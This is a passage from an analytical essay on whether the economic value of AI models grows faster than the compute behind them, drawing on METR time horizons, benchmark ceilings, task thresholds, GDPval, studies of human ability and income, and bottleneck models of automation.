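The theorem for unbounded measures also requires regular growth, meaning that the measure's rate of increase relative to log log C must eventually keep rising or keep falling. Otherwise a measure could stay flat for long stretches and then jump by a full point, and each jump would reopen the gap, however rare the jumps became. Compute doesn't have to grow exponentially, though. If both developers' compute grew only as a power of time, the same measures would still be meek, but the gaps would take longer to close.

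### Two engineers and a chess engine

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. The share of work that is right cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the length of a task has no upper limit.

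The constants behind their projections, most of which come from METR, allow a rough calculation. If both developers start level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, then after four years the big spender's model completes 89 per cent of one-hour tasks and the fixed-budget model 56 per cent. After ten years, both complete more than 97 per cent, and an engineer who gives them one-hour tasks would hardly notice a difference. Between years four and ten, however, the big spender's time horizon grows from 11 hours to about 14,000, or roughly seven working years, while the fixed-budget developer's grows from 1.3 hours to 68, or less than two working weeks. These figures extend an old trend very far and are not a forecast, but they show how the gap between the two developers' models can nearly close on one measure while it widens on another.

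Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for multiplying compute depends on which measures the leading developers can charge for. That is right, but the spending can be worthwhile even if the gap later closes. On one-hour tasks, the big spender's lead grows for three or four years before it shrinks, and a developer might recover its costs in that time. Their framework also leaves out winner-take-all contests, such as a government contract that might go to the highest-scoring model even if its lead is tiny.

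Chess shows how closely the two kinds of measure can be related. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, which works like a number of lottery tickets in a draw to decide the winner. Against a player with 1 ticket, a player with 9 wins 90 per cent of games, a player with 99 wins 99 per cent, and a player with 999 wins 99.9 per cent. Strength can rise for ever, but the win rate can't pass 100 per cent. The Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale. Several studies of game-playing programs have found that Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which makes strength a power of compute. The same games therefore give a win rate that flattens, an Elo rating that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and a strength that grows exponentially with that logarithm. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants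 to do that doesn't need a stronger program.

### Ceilings and missing buyers

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) bases investment advice on a measure with a ceiling. It plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against training compute, and treats a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for AGI. An S-shaped curve through two models' scores levels off near 95 per cent. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI and that investors should look for a "killer app" instead of a bigger model.

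The flattening is built into the test, because no model can score above 100 per cent and gains have to shrink near the top however useful the models become. Going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of mistakes. If a job needs twenty correct answers in a row, and each is independent of the others, that raises the chance of success from 12 to 36 per cent. The curve is also weak evidence, because results from two models are too few to locate the bend in an S-curve. Shukla applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted that exponent to the number of parameters. Their exponent for compute is about 0.15.

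A test score with a ceiling is still the right guide for a customer who needs nothing above that ceiling. Shukla may be right that investors should prefer applications to bigger models, but the slope of a test score can't establish that. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that accuracy can't show whether growth is exponential because it is bounded. METR developed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem.

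Choosing a measure just because it has no ceiling leads to the opposite mistake. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no upper limit. A firm that gives an AI system 1,000 tasks a month and loses $100 on each mistake would save $9,000 a month by going from one nine to two. The third nine would save another $900 and the fourth another $90. However many nines the system gains, the firm can never save more than the $10,000 a month it was losing at one nine.

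The result changes if the firm responds to better reliability by giving AI more important work. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about AI misbehaviour, which could become rarer yet cause more expected harm if each instance did enough additional damage. Whether greater reliability is worth paying for therefore depends on how customers would use it.

### Acceleration over time

METR's data on AI capability bend upwards over time, which can look like support for Altman. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a similar change on its own scale, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. This evidence is weaker, because the 1.95-fold speed-up is just below the paper's threshold for detecting an acceleration,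 and the method falsely detected acceleration in 38 per cent of tests on simulated data that had none.

Even a clear acceleration would show only that capability is improving faster. Altman's claim is about how much each step in capability is worth, regardless of when it arrives. The steps could come faster while each is worth less than the one before.

Super-exponential growth over time can take different forms. Ord shows that if capability, A, grows at a rate of A × log A, it rises as a double exponential, which eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. If it grows at a rate of A², the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. Neither formula includes the value of that capability.

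Revenue charts can be misread in the same way. Suppose a developer's revenue triples every year while its effective compute grows 15-fold, the rate estimated earlier for the leading models. Revenue is then growing exponentially over time, but k is only about 0.4. If growth in effective compute sped up to 50-fold a year and k stayed the same, revenue would grow almost fivefold a year. Revenue growth would have accelerated even though returns to compute were diminishing throughout.

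## Tasks that pay only once a model is good enough

A tax return that is 90 per cent right is worth little to the person who has to sign it, because finding the mistakes can take as long as doing the return again. For work like this, a model is worth nothing until its capability reaches a threshold, and after that it is worth the full price of the job. Thresholds are the most concrete reason value might accelerate, since a modest gain in capability could move a model past many of them at once.

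### Where the thresholds lie

Suppose that every task has one threshold and a fixed worth. A model's value, V, is then the combined worth of all the tasks whose thresholds lie at or below its capability, c. Let g(c) be the density of thresholds, weighted by what the tasks are worth. Then

V(c) = ∫ g(x) dx over all x ≤ c, so V′(c) = g(c) and V″(c) = g′(c)

A small increase in capability adds the value of the tasks whose thresholds fall within that increase. Equal increases add more value each time only while the thresholds get closer together or the tasks become more valuable. Once each increase starts to unlock less value than the one before, total value still grows, but more slowly.

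Thresholds alone therefore don't imply acceleration. If a few tasks are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between, in a bell-shaped distribution, then value follows an S-curve as capability rises. In the table below, the tasks are worth $1,000 billion a year in total, and each step of capability is one standard deviation, which takes ten times the effective compute of the step before. The figures are invented, but the proportions are those of any normal distribution.

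| Capability, in standard deviations from the average threshold | Value ($ billion) | Added by this step | Value multiplied by | Elasticity (k) over this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.3 | | | |
| −2 | 23 | 21 | 17 | 1.23 |
| −1 | 159 | 136 | 7.0 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 500 | 341 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 841 | 341 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 977 | 136 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

Value accelerates up to the middle of the table, but only in the weakest sense, that each step adds more dollars than the one before. The percentage gain shrinks at every step, so value is never exponential in capability, let alone super-exponential. A developer whose gains rose from $21 billion to $136 billion to $341 billion might well believe that its returns were increasing, even though k had already fallen to 0.5.

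For k to stay at 1, each step would have to open up work worth ten times as much in total as the work opened up by the step before. That could happen over a limited range, and new kinds of difficult work might keep appearing. But nobody has measured how these thresholds are distributed across the economy. Hao and Merrill, who build customers' demand from such thresholds, assume that the density of thresholds never rises with quality, and this assumption rules out acceleration on their scale.

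### Long chains of small steps

Reliability is one reason to expect many thresholds to lie close together. If a task has n steps, and a model gets each one wrong with probability e and never recovers from a mistake, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises accuracy on a test of single steps only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37 to 90 per cent. The length of task that the model completes half the time, approximately ln 2 ÷ e, rises from 69 steps to 693.

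*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is.

The economist Michael Kremer applied the same multiplication to firms in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes several tasks, and its expected value is proportional to the workers' chances of doing each task properly, multiplied together. If ten workers do one task each and succeed 90 per cent of the time, all ten tasks are done properly 35 per cent of the time. If each worker's success rate rises to 99 per cent, that figure rises to 90 per cent. Small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in output and pay. Kremer also concluded that the best workers will tend to work together,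 because a mistake wastes more when everyone else has done well.

For AI, the effect depends on how many of the ten tasks in the chain a model handles. An improvement from 90 to 99 per cent raises output by 10 per cent if the model does one task, and multiplies it by 2.6 if the model does all ten.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers, then gave it one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Among those that answered without reasoning first, even the best, a model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns, because the error rate rose as the task went on.

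To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of mistakes in it. The more mistakes it contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models kept going for longer but still had this tendency, whereas models that reason before answering did not. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Much of the gain in length therefore came from extra inference compute.

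A constant error rate fits more realistic work better than this experiment suggests. Ord could explain models' success rates on METR's software tasks by assuming that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Each model then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a half-life of 40 hours would complete 13-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 35 minutes. The rule is rough, and it can't explain Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

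### How task length responds to compute

Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate. If errors fall as compute to the power 0.154, as the loss above the floor does in the Chinchilla formula, length grows as compute to the power 0.154. Ten times the compute would then make tasks only 1.4 times as long. Going from 69 steps to 693 raises accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it requires a tenfold drop in the error rate, which would take about three million times the compute.

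METR's time horizon offers a more direct test. METR has software engineers and AI models attempt the same tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it uses an expert's figure for the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time humans take, and reads the horizon off that curve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 to keep up with better models.

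To isolate the effect of compute, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family were trained with the same methods. It estimates that the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. This exponent is about three times the one from the loss formula, probably because models can catch some of their own mistakes and because failures on real tasks don't track the loss exactly. It is near the bottom of the 0.44 to 0.74 range implied by *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

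The evidence is thin, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models, but even at 0.454, a task's value would have to grow as its length to the power of 2.2 for k to reach 1.

A second comparison in the same paper is more favourable to Altman. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's total research and development compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its models, which suggests an elasticity of about 1. Some of that compute went into developing better algorithms. k is measured against effective compute, which includes those algorithmic gains, so it is lower than this elasticity. However, OpenAI also benefited from ideas that other people published, and comparing the two trends attributes all of that progress to OpenAI's own spending.

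METR's newest results show much faster growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an exponent of 0.454 predicts only 3.4-fold growth in the horizon, or a doubling about every seven months, the pace from 2019 to 2025.

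Either each increase in effective compute now lengthens the tasks models can complete by more than it used to, or effective compute is growing faster. There is some evidence for faster growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR study of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). If effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, its annual growth would rise from 15-fold to 225-fold. With the exponent still at 0.454, the horizon would then grow about 12-fold a year, close to what METR reports. So if Anthropic is typical of the leading developers, faster growth in effective compute could explain the whole speed-up, without any improvement in returns.

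The horizon estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the collection then contained few very long tasks; METR's update added longer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that errors in the human times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The exponent depends on how fast horizons grow, so an error that multiplied them all by the same amount would not change it.

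### What a longer task is worth

Sinha and colleagues suggest that economic value may follow task length, since employers often pay people for their time. But eight one-hour tasks cost an employer as much as one eight-hour task, and a model limited to short tasks can already do the one-hour ones. Handling longer tasks adds only the work that was previously too long for the model and that nobody could split into shorter pieces. The model must handle the full length of such a task before the task pays, so the value of a longer limit depends on how much of this work falls between the old limit and the new one.

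The time spent checking a model's work also matters. Suppose an engineer gives a model a piece of work that would take her L minutes, checks the result in ten minutes, and does the work herself if the model has failed. If the model succeeds with probability p, she saves pL − 10 minutes on average. She spends too much time checking if the pieces are short, and the model fails too often if they are long. She can use Ord's half-life rule to calculate the best length.

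| Time horizon | Best length of each piece | Working time saved | Saved on a 20-hour task that she can't split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.2 hours | 71% | 5% |
| 50 hours | 3.6 hours | 90% | 75% |
| 500 hours | 11 hours | 97% | 96% |

When she can split the work, the first tenfold increase in the horizon saves another 19 per cent of her time and the second only 7 per cent. When she can't split it, the first increase saves a great deal of time, because it takes the model from almost useless to mostly dependable, and the second saves much less. The time saved in either column doesn't grow nearly in proportion to the horizon, because the model can't save more time than the job takes. To gain more, she would have to take on projects that weren't worth doing before.

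Ten minutes is also an optimistic estimate of how long checking takes. A program can test some code in seconds, but someone who asks for a legal opinion may need another lawyer to read it. At a 50 per cent success rate, handing over a task saves no time if checking the result takes half as long as doing the task.

### Evidence from paid work

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval provides real numbers for this calculation. It covers 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or design with a human expert's without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judge its work to be at least as good.

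On the tasks that OpenAI used to estimate savings, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review it, so reviewing took 27 per cent as long as doing the work. A model therefore has to score above 27 per cent before it saves any time. GPT-5 scored 39 per cent in 2025, which implies a saving of about 12 per cent after the reviewer has redone the failures. GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent that December, which implies a saving of 44 per cent, so the time saved rose almost fourfold while the score rose 1.8-fold.

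This acceleration is real and comes from a threshold, but it fades quickly. GPT-5.4 scored 83 per cent in March 2026, which implies a saving of 56 per cent. Even a perfect model would save only 73 per cent unless checking also became faster. The estimate assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, is a stricter test. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development, that took professionals 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work in place of the professional's. At launch, the best agent's work was acceptable on 2.5 per cent of the projects, when the best score on GDPval was 48 per cent.

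Task length explains only part of this difference. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the half-life rule, fitted to GDPval's 48 per cent, would still predict success on about 28 per cent of projects that long. Many of the projects also needed skills with video, sound or 3D models that software agents then lacked. A client who wants a finished animation won't pay for a good script with bad pictures, so a model that does one essential part badly earns nothing.

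The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Maintainers might reject code that works but is hard to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent, in the comparison Anthropic published in November. The other half of its changes might save a programmer time, but they don't remove the need for one.

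Work that depends on judgement seems to have even higher thresholds. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so models have improved fastest on the work that is easiest to check. Judgement is harder to train and costs more to check, so models may have to improve a lot before customers can save much by giving them this work.

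### The burst of solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics shows what can happen when many thresholds lie close together. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

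At an annual rate, that is 16 times the old record. Even if capability was growing twice as fast as before, an eightfold difference remains. A dense cluster of thresholds could explain it, and the cluster seems to include both famous and obscure problems. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. For comparison, before the burst, a website that lists the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

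However, part of the burst reflects how much effort went into trying problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to its model. A problem stays open until someone asks a capable model to solve it, so models may have been able to solve many of these problems months before anyone noticed. The paper also reports that only 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 per cent are special cases.

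They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the figure rises to between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very little beside a mathematician's salary. The value of the results is much less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects that the ideas would eventually lead to some if people came to understand them. The threshold model depends on what each result is worth to somebody, but a count of solved problems gives them all the same weight. The list of 100 also has only 68 problems left, so the rate of the past six months can't last much more than another year on it.

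### When a better model adds nothing

The leading models are already good enough for a great deal of ordinary work. Once a model can reliably read the total off an invoice, transcribe a clear recording or sort customers' emails by subject, a more capable model will produce the same result. Such work may be worth a lot in total, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for the next model unless greater reliability or speed would save money.

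Some harms follow the same pattern. Fogelson and colleagues point out that once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign, most of the damage may already be possible, so further gains in capability would add little. Private and social value can therefore have different capability thresholds, and a single improvement can cross both.

Routine work is useful to an AI developer because it recurs. A firm has new invoices every month, whereas a mathematician needs only one proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But any model above the threshold can process the invoices, including last year's model at a much lower price. To keep earning more from better models, a developer needs difficult tasks that customers will keep paying for, such as running a large software project whose problems change every week.

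## What differences in human ability suggest

Psychologists and economists have collected decades of data on what differences in human ability are worth. If slightly more able people achieve far more than their colleagues, slightly more capable models might too. The evidence for this pattern in people is strongest in scientific research, where achievement keeps rising with ability up to the highest levels measured, and much weaker in income.

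### Research and invention

Every contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad attempts the same six problems for a score out of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average contestant scored 16. After adjustment for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications in mathematics, 4.3 per cent more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

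These percentages compound to about twice the publications and three times the citations over the 26 points between an average score and full marks. But Agarwal and Gaule fitted a formula that assumes exponential growth, so their estimate can't show whether the true curve is steeper or flatter.

Their most striking figure is that an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. This ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine of the contestants, or 0.2 per cent, won the medal. It also exaggerates differences in output. The prize committee awards at most four medals every four years, so a small edge over the next-best mathematician can decide who gets one.

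The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers a wider range of careers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have given the SAT, an American university admission test, to very able children by the age of 13 and followed them into adulthood. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability. More than 25 years after the test, 13.2 per cent of the top-scoring quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent of the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, 10.5 per cent had an income in the national top 5 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter.

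Lubinski and Benbow conclude that more ability doesn't stop mattering above some threshold. Earlier researchers thought they had found such a threshold, partly because their tests were too easy to separate the very able from the exceptionally able. More advanced degrees don't fully explain why high scorers do better. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares 1,586 participants with others whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each level, people with higher early mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

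Returns to ability can continue without accelerating. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) found that 4.1 per cent of two groups of gifted children had gained tenure at a major research university. For two groups from the top 1 in 10,000, Lubinski and Benbow report shares of 4.3 and 7.5 per cent. Children with much rarer scores were therefore between 1.05 and 1.8 times as likely to get such a post. The true gap is probably wider, because researchers had followed the top groups for about ten years less. Tenure is also a yes-or-no outcome, so a professor who transforms a field counts the same as one who doesn't.

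What people achieve with their ability also depends on their surroundings. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They estimate that this gap is about as large as the one between contestants whose scores differ by 13 points.

A good Olympiad score may also identify teenagers who love mathematics and will stick at it. In a later paper, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang recommend using Olympiads to find future innovators early, and this can work even if problem-solving skill is only part of why those people succeed. Training a model until it gets full marks may not improve the other qualities that made the score a good predictor in people.

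### Income

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) reports that income rises by $234 to $616 a year for each IQ point. This relationship is linear, though people in online debates sometimes cite the paper as evidence that returns to intelligence are exponential. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) describes the sample as 7,403 Americans, most in their mid-forties, and puts the income difference between an IQ of 100 and one of 130 at $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

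Zagorsky found no statistically significant relation between IQ and wealth. The only curve he reports is for financial trouble, such as missed bills and credit cards at their limit, which was sometimes more common at higher scores. His data show no steep rise in income at the highest IQs, but they can't rule one out, because only about 170 people in a sample of this size would have an IQ above 130.

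Larger samples also show little acceleration. Four cohort studies followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some from as early as 1957. Ability in youth was either related to later outcomes in a roughly linear way or barely related to them, and nearly all the departures from a straight line were too small to matter.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to the cognitive tests they had taken for compulsory military service. Wages and ability rose together up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested luck and social background as explanations, and cautioned that the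 result may not hold in other countries, for women or for other kinds of ability.

The plateau describes how able high earners are, not how much able people earn, so it doesn't prove that extra ability stops raising income. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 brilliant men reach a top income, and 2 per cent of 10,000 ordinary men do. Ordinary men would then outnumber brilliant ones among the top earners by 200 to 100, even though a brilliant man was five times as likely to get there.

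There is no plateau in Finland either. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar military tests for more than 330,000 men and found that average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top of the earnings distribution. Looking instead at how earnings varied with ability, he found that average earnings rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that.

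The choice of percentiles may explain some of this last steepening. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile covers about one standard deviation, while going from the 50th to the 59th covers less than a quarter of one. However, Finland's records cap the highest wages, which could hide a steeper rise. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ.

The chance of being an inventor rises more sharply with ability than pay does. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

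Supporters of accelerating returns can also point to comparisons between countries. *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* uses international school tests to measure ability, and finds that output and scientific achievement rise more steeply at higher levels of ability. Such comparisons might capture benefits that wages don't reflect, since a scientist's discovery helps many people who never pay her. But rich countries can afford better schools, so the relation probably exists partly because productivity raises test scores.

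### Why the best performers earn so much more

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the high incomes of star singers and athletes by how many customers each can reach. A singer puts the same effort into a recording whether ten people buy it or ten million, so the best singer can serve the whole market. These incomes therefore may not show that a little more talent is worth a fortune in itself.

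Suppose two recordings each cost $10, and a million listeners all find the first one 1 per cent better. The first singer sells a million copies and the second sells none. If the first recording didn't exist, the listeners would have bought the second and enjoyed it almost as much. A very small difference in quality can therefore produce an enormous difference in pay.

Rosen's theory also requires that customers won't accept a larger amount of something worse. For example, two mediocre concerts don't make up for missing a great one. Where customers will accept that trade, the best performer has much less of an advantage.

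A related theory explains the pay of chief executives. *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), traces its development. A manager who raises profits by 0.1 per cent adds $10 million a year at a company that earns $10 billion, but only $10,000 at one that earns $10 million. The biggest companies therefore bid the most for managers who are slightly better. The extra profit is large mainly because the company is, so the managers needn't be extraordinary. According to the NZ Herald, a study led by Renée Adams found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability.

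AI fits part of Rosen's theory well, because a developer can offer one model to the whole world. A slightly better model might therefore win a large share of the market, as the better singer did. But if the second singer cut her price to $5, many listeners would accept a recording that was 1 per cent worse. AI customers can also choose a slightly worse model at a lower price, so the leading developer can quickly lose the reward for coming first even if its model remains the best.

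### From people to AI models

IQ has no natural unit, so it can't settle whether returns accelerate. Psychologists rank people by their test results and assign scores that follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who goes from 100 to 115 overtakes 34 per cent of the population, while someone who goes from 145 to 160 overtakes about 0.13 per cent. Both steps are 15 points, but nothing in this method makes them equal amounts of ability. As with benchmark scores, a different spacing could turn a straight line, including Zagorsky's, into a curve. This weakens the case against acceleration as well as the case for it.

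Relating ability to compute avoids the problem, at least in principle. If the Olympiad results carried over to AI, going from zero to full marks would multiply a model's publications by about three and its citations by about six. With citations as the measure of value, the elasticity of value to compute (k) would reach 1 only if a developer could cover the whole range of scores with at most six times the effective compute. If it took a hundred times the compute, k would be about 0.4.

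For comparison, OpenAI's o1 needed about a hundred times the inference compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent on AIME, an easier contest. Inference compute isn't the same as effective compute, though. Citations are also a poor measure of what research is worth, since one discovery can matter more than a thousand ordinary papers. Still, the human data don't come close to showing that k is above 1.

The data also cover a narrow range of ability. Most AI developers want to know what the next model will be worth, and on some tasks that model will be better than any person. In mathematics, models have already helped to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Studies of people can't show whether returns keep rising at the same rate beyond the highest level of human ability.

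The comparison with human ability is weaker still because AI models can be copied. Patients compete for the best surgeon's time because she can't be in two operating theatres at once, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. If a model solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time, 14 independent attempts give it a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, slightly better than one attempt by a model that succeeds half the time. If customers can recognise a correct answer at no cost, they have no reason to pay more than about 14 times as much per attempt for the better model.

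Running more copies of a weaker model helps much less if they all make the same mistake, and it doesn't help at all with a problem that the model can never solve. Research has many such problems, and the argument from human ability is strongest there, because the Olympiad and precocious-youth studies found no point in the human range at which greater ability stopped leading to more discoveries. These studies give a developer reason to expect that scientists would still have a use for a model better than a typical professor, but not that each improvement would be worth more than the last.

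## Work that AI cannot yet do, and what happens as it shrinks

Very few products require only work that AI can do. A new bridge needs engineering calculations, but it also needs planning permission, steel and welders. If AI did the calculations for free, the builder would save money but still have to wait for the steel. A bottleneck is an essential input that AI doesn't supply. Bottlenecks limit the value of a more capable model, but removing the last few could be worth an enormous amount.

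### The simplest model

Suppose a firm's staff need 100 hours for each job, and AI takes over a share f of those hours at no cost. The rest of the work takes as long as before. The staff then spend 100 × (1 − f) hours on each job, so they can finish 1/(1 − f) times as many jobs in the same time. Output doubles when AI does 50 per cent of the work, rises tenfold at 90 per cent and rises a hundredfold at 99 per cent.

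When AI takes over the first 10 per cent of the work, output rises by only 11 per cent, but raising its share from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by ten. So small gains today don't rule out very large ones later.

This formula supports Altman's third observation better than anything in his essay. If each step of capability let AI take over another tenth of the original work, output would grow super-exponentially, with the percentage gain rising at every step, from 11 per cent at the first to 100 per cent at the ninth, and having no limit at the tenth. But if each step takes ten times the effective compute, the elasticity of value to compute (k) stays below 1 until AI does about 96 per cent of the work.

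The steps needn't be equal. In the earlier model of thresholds, each task had value on its own, and k fell from 1.23 to 0.07 as capability rose. The table below uses the same bell curve of thresholds, but now every task is a necessary part of one product.

| Capability, in standard deviations from the average threshold | Share of work AI does | Output, compared with no AI | Elasticity (k) over this step |
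|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.2 times | |
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 0.23 |
| 1 | 84% | 6.3 times | 0.50 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 44 times | 0.84 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 741 times | 1.23 |

The values of k are the same as before, but in reverse order. Returns diminish if the tasks are useful separately and increase if they are useful only together. The economy contains both kinds of task. A firm benefits from automatic invoice processing whatever else AI can do, but an AI-designed drug earns nothing until somebody has tested it.

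Some of the simple model's assumptions exaggerate the gains from AI. It assumes that AI is free, that every freed worker can move to the remaining tasks, and that customers want a hundred times as many jobs done. But it also assumes that firms can't save on scarce work by using more of the cheap kind, which makes the gains look too small.

### How far cheap work can replace scarce work

Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using 0.5 per cent more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. The cheaper input's share of spending then falls, because the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price. When σ is 1, the shares stay the same, and when σ is above 1, the cheaper input's share rises.

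Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to a whole economy. In their model, output is

Y = A × (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i and A is the general level of technology. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ puts it below 1. Even an unlimited amount of some tasks then leaves output finite, because the tasks that people still do hold it back.

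As machines take over more tasks, the share of spending that goes to automated work rises. But automated work also gets cheaper, which lowers that share. The economist William Baumol described this second effect, now called the cost disease, in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it.

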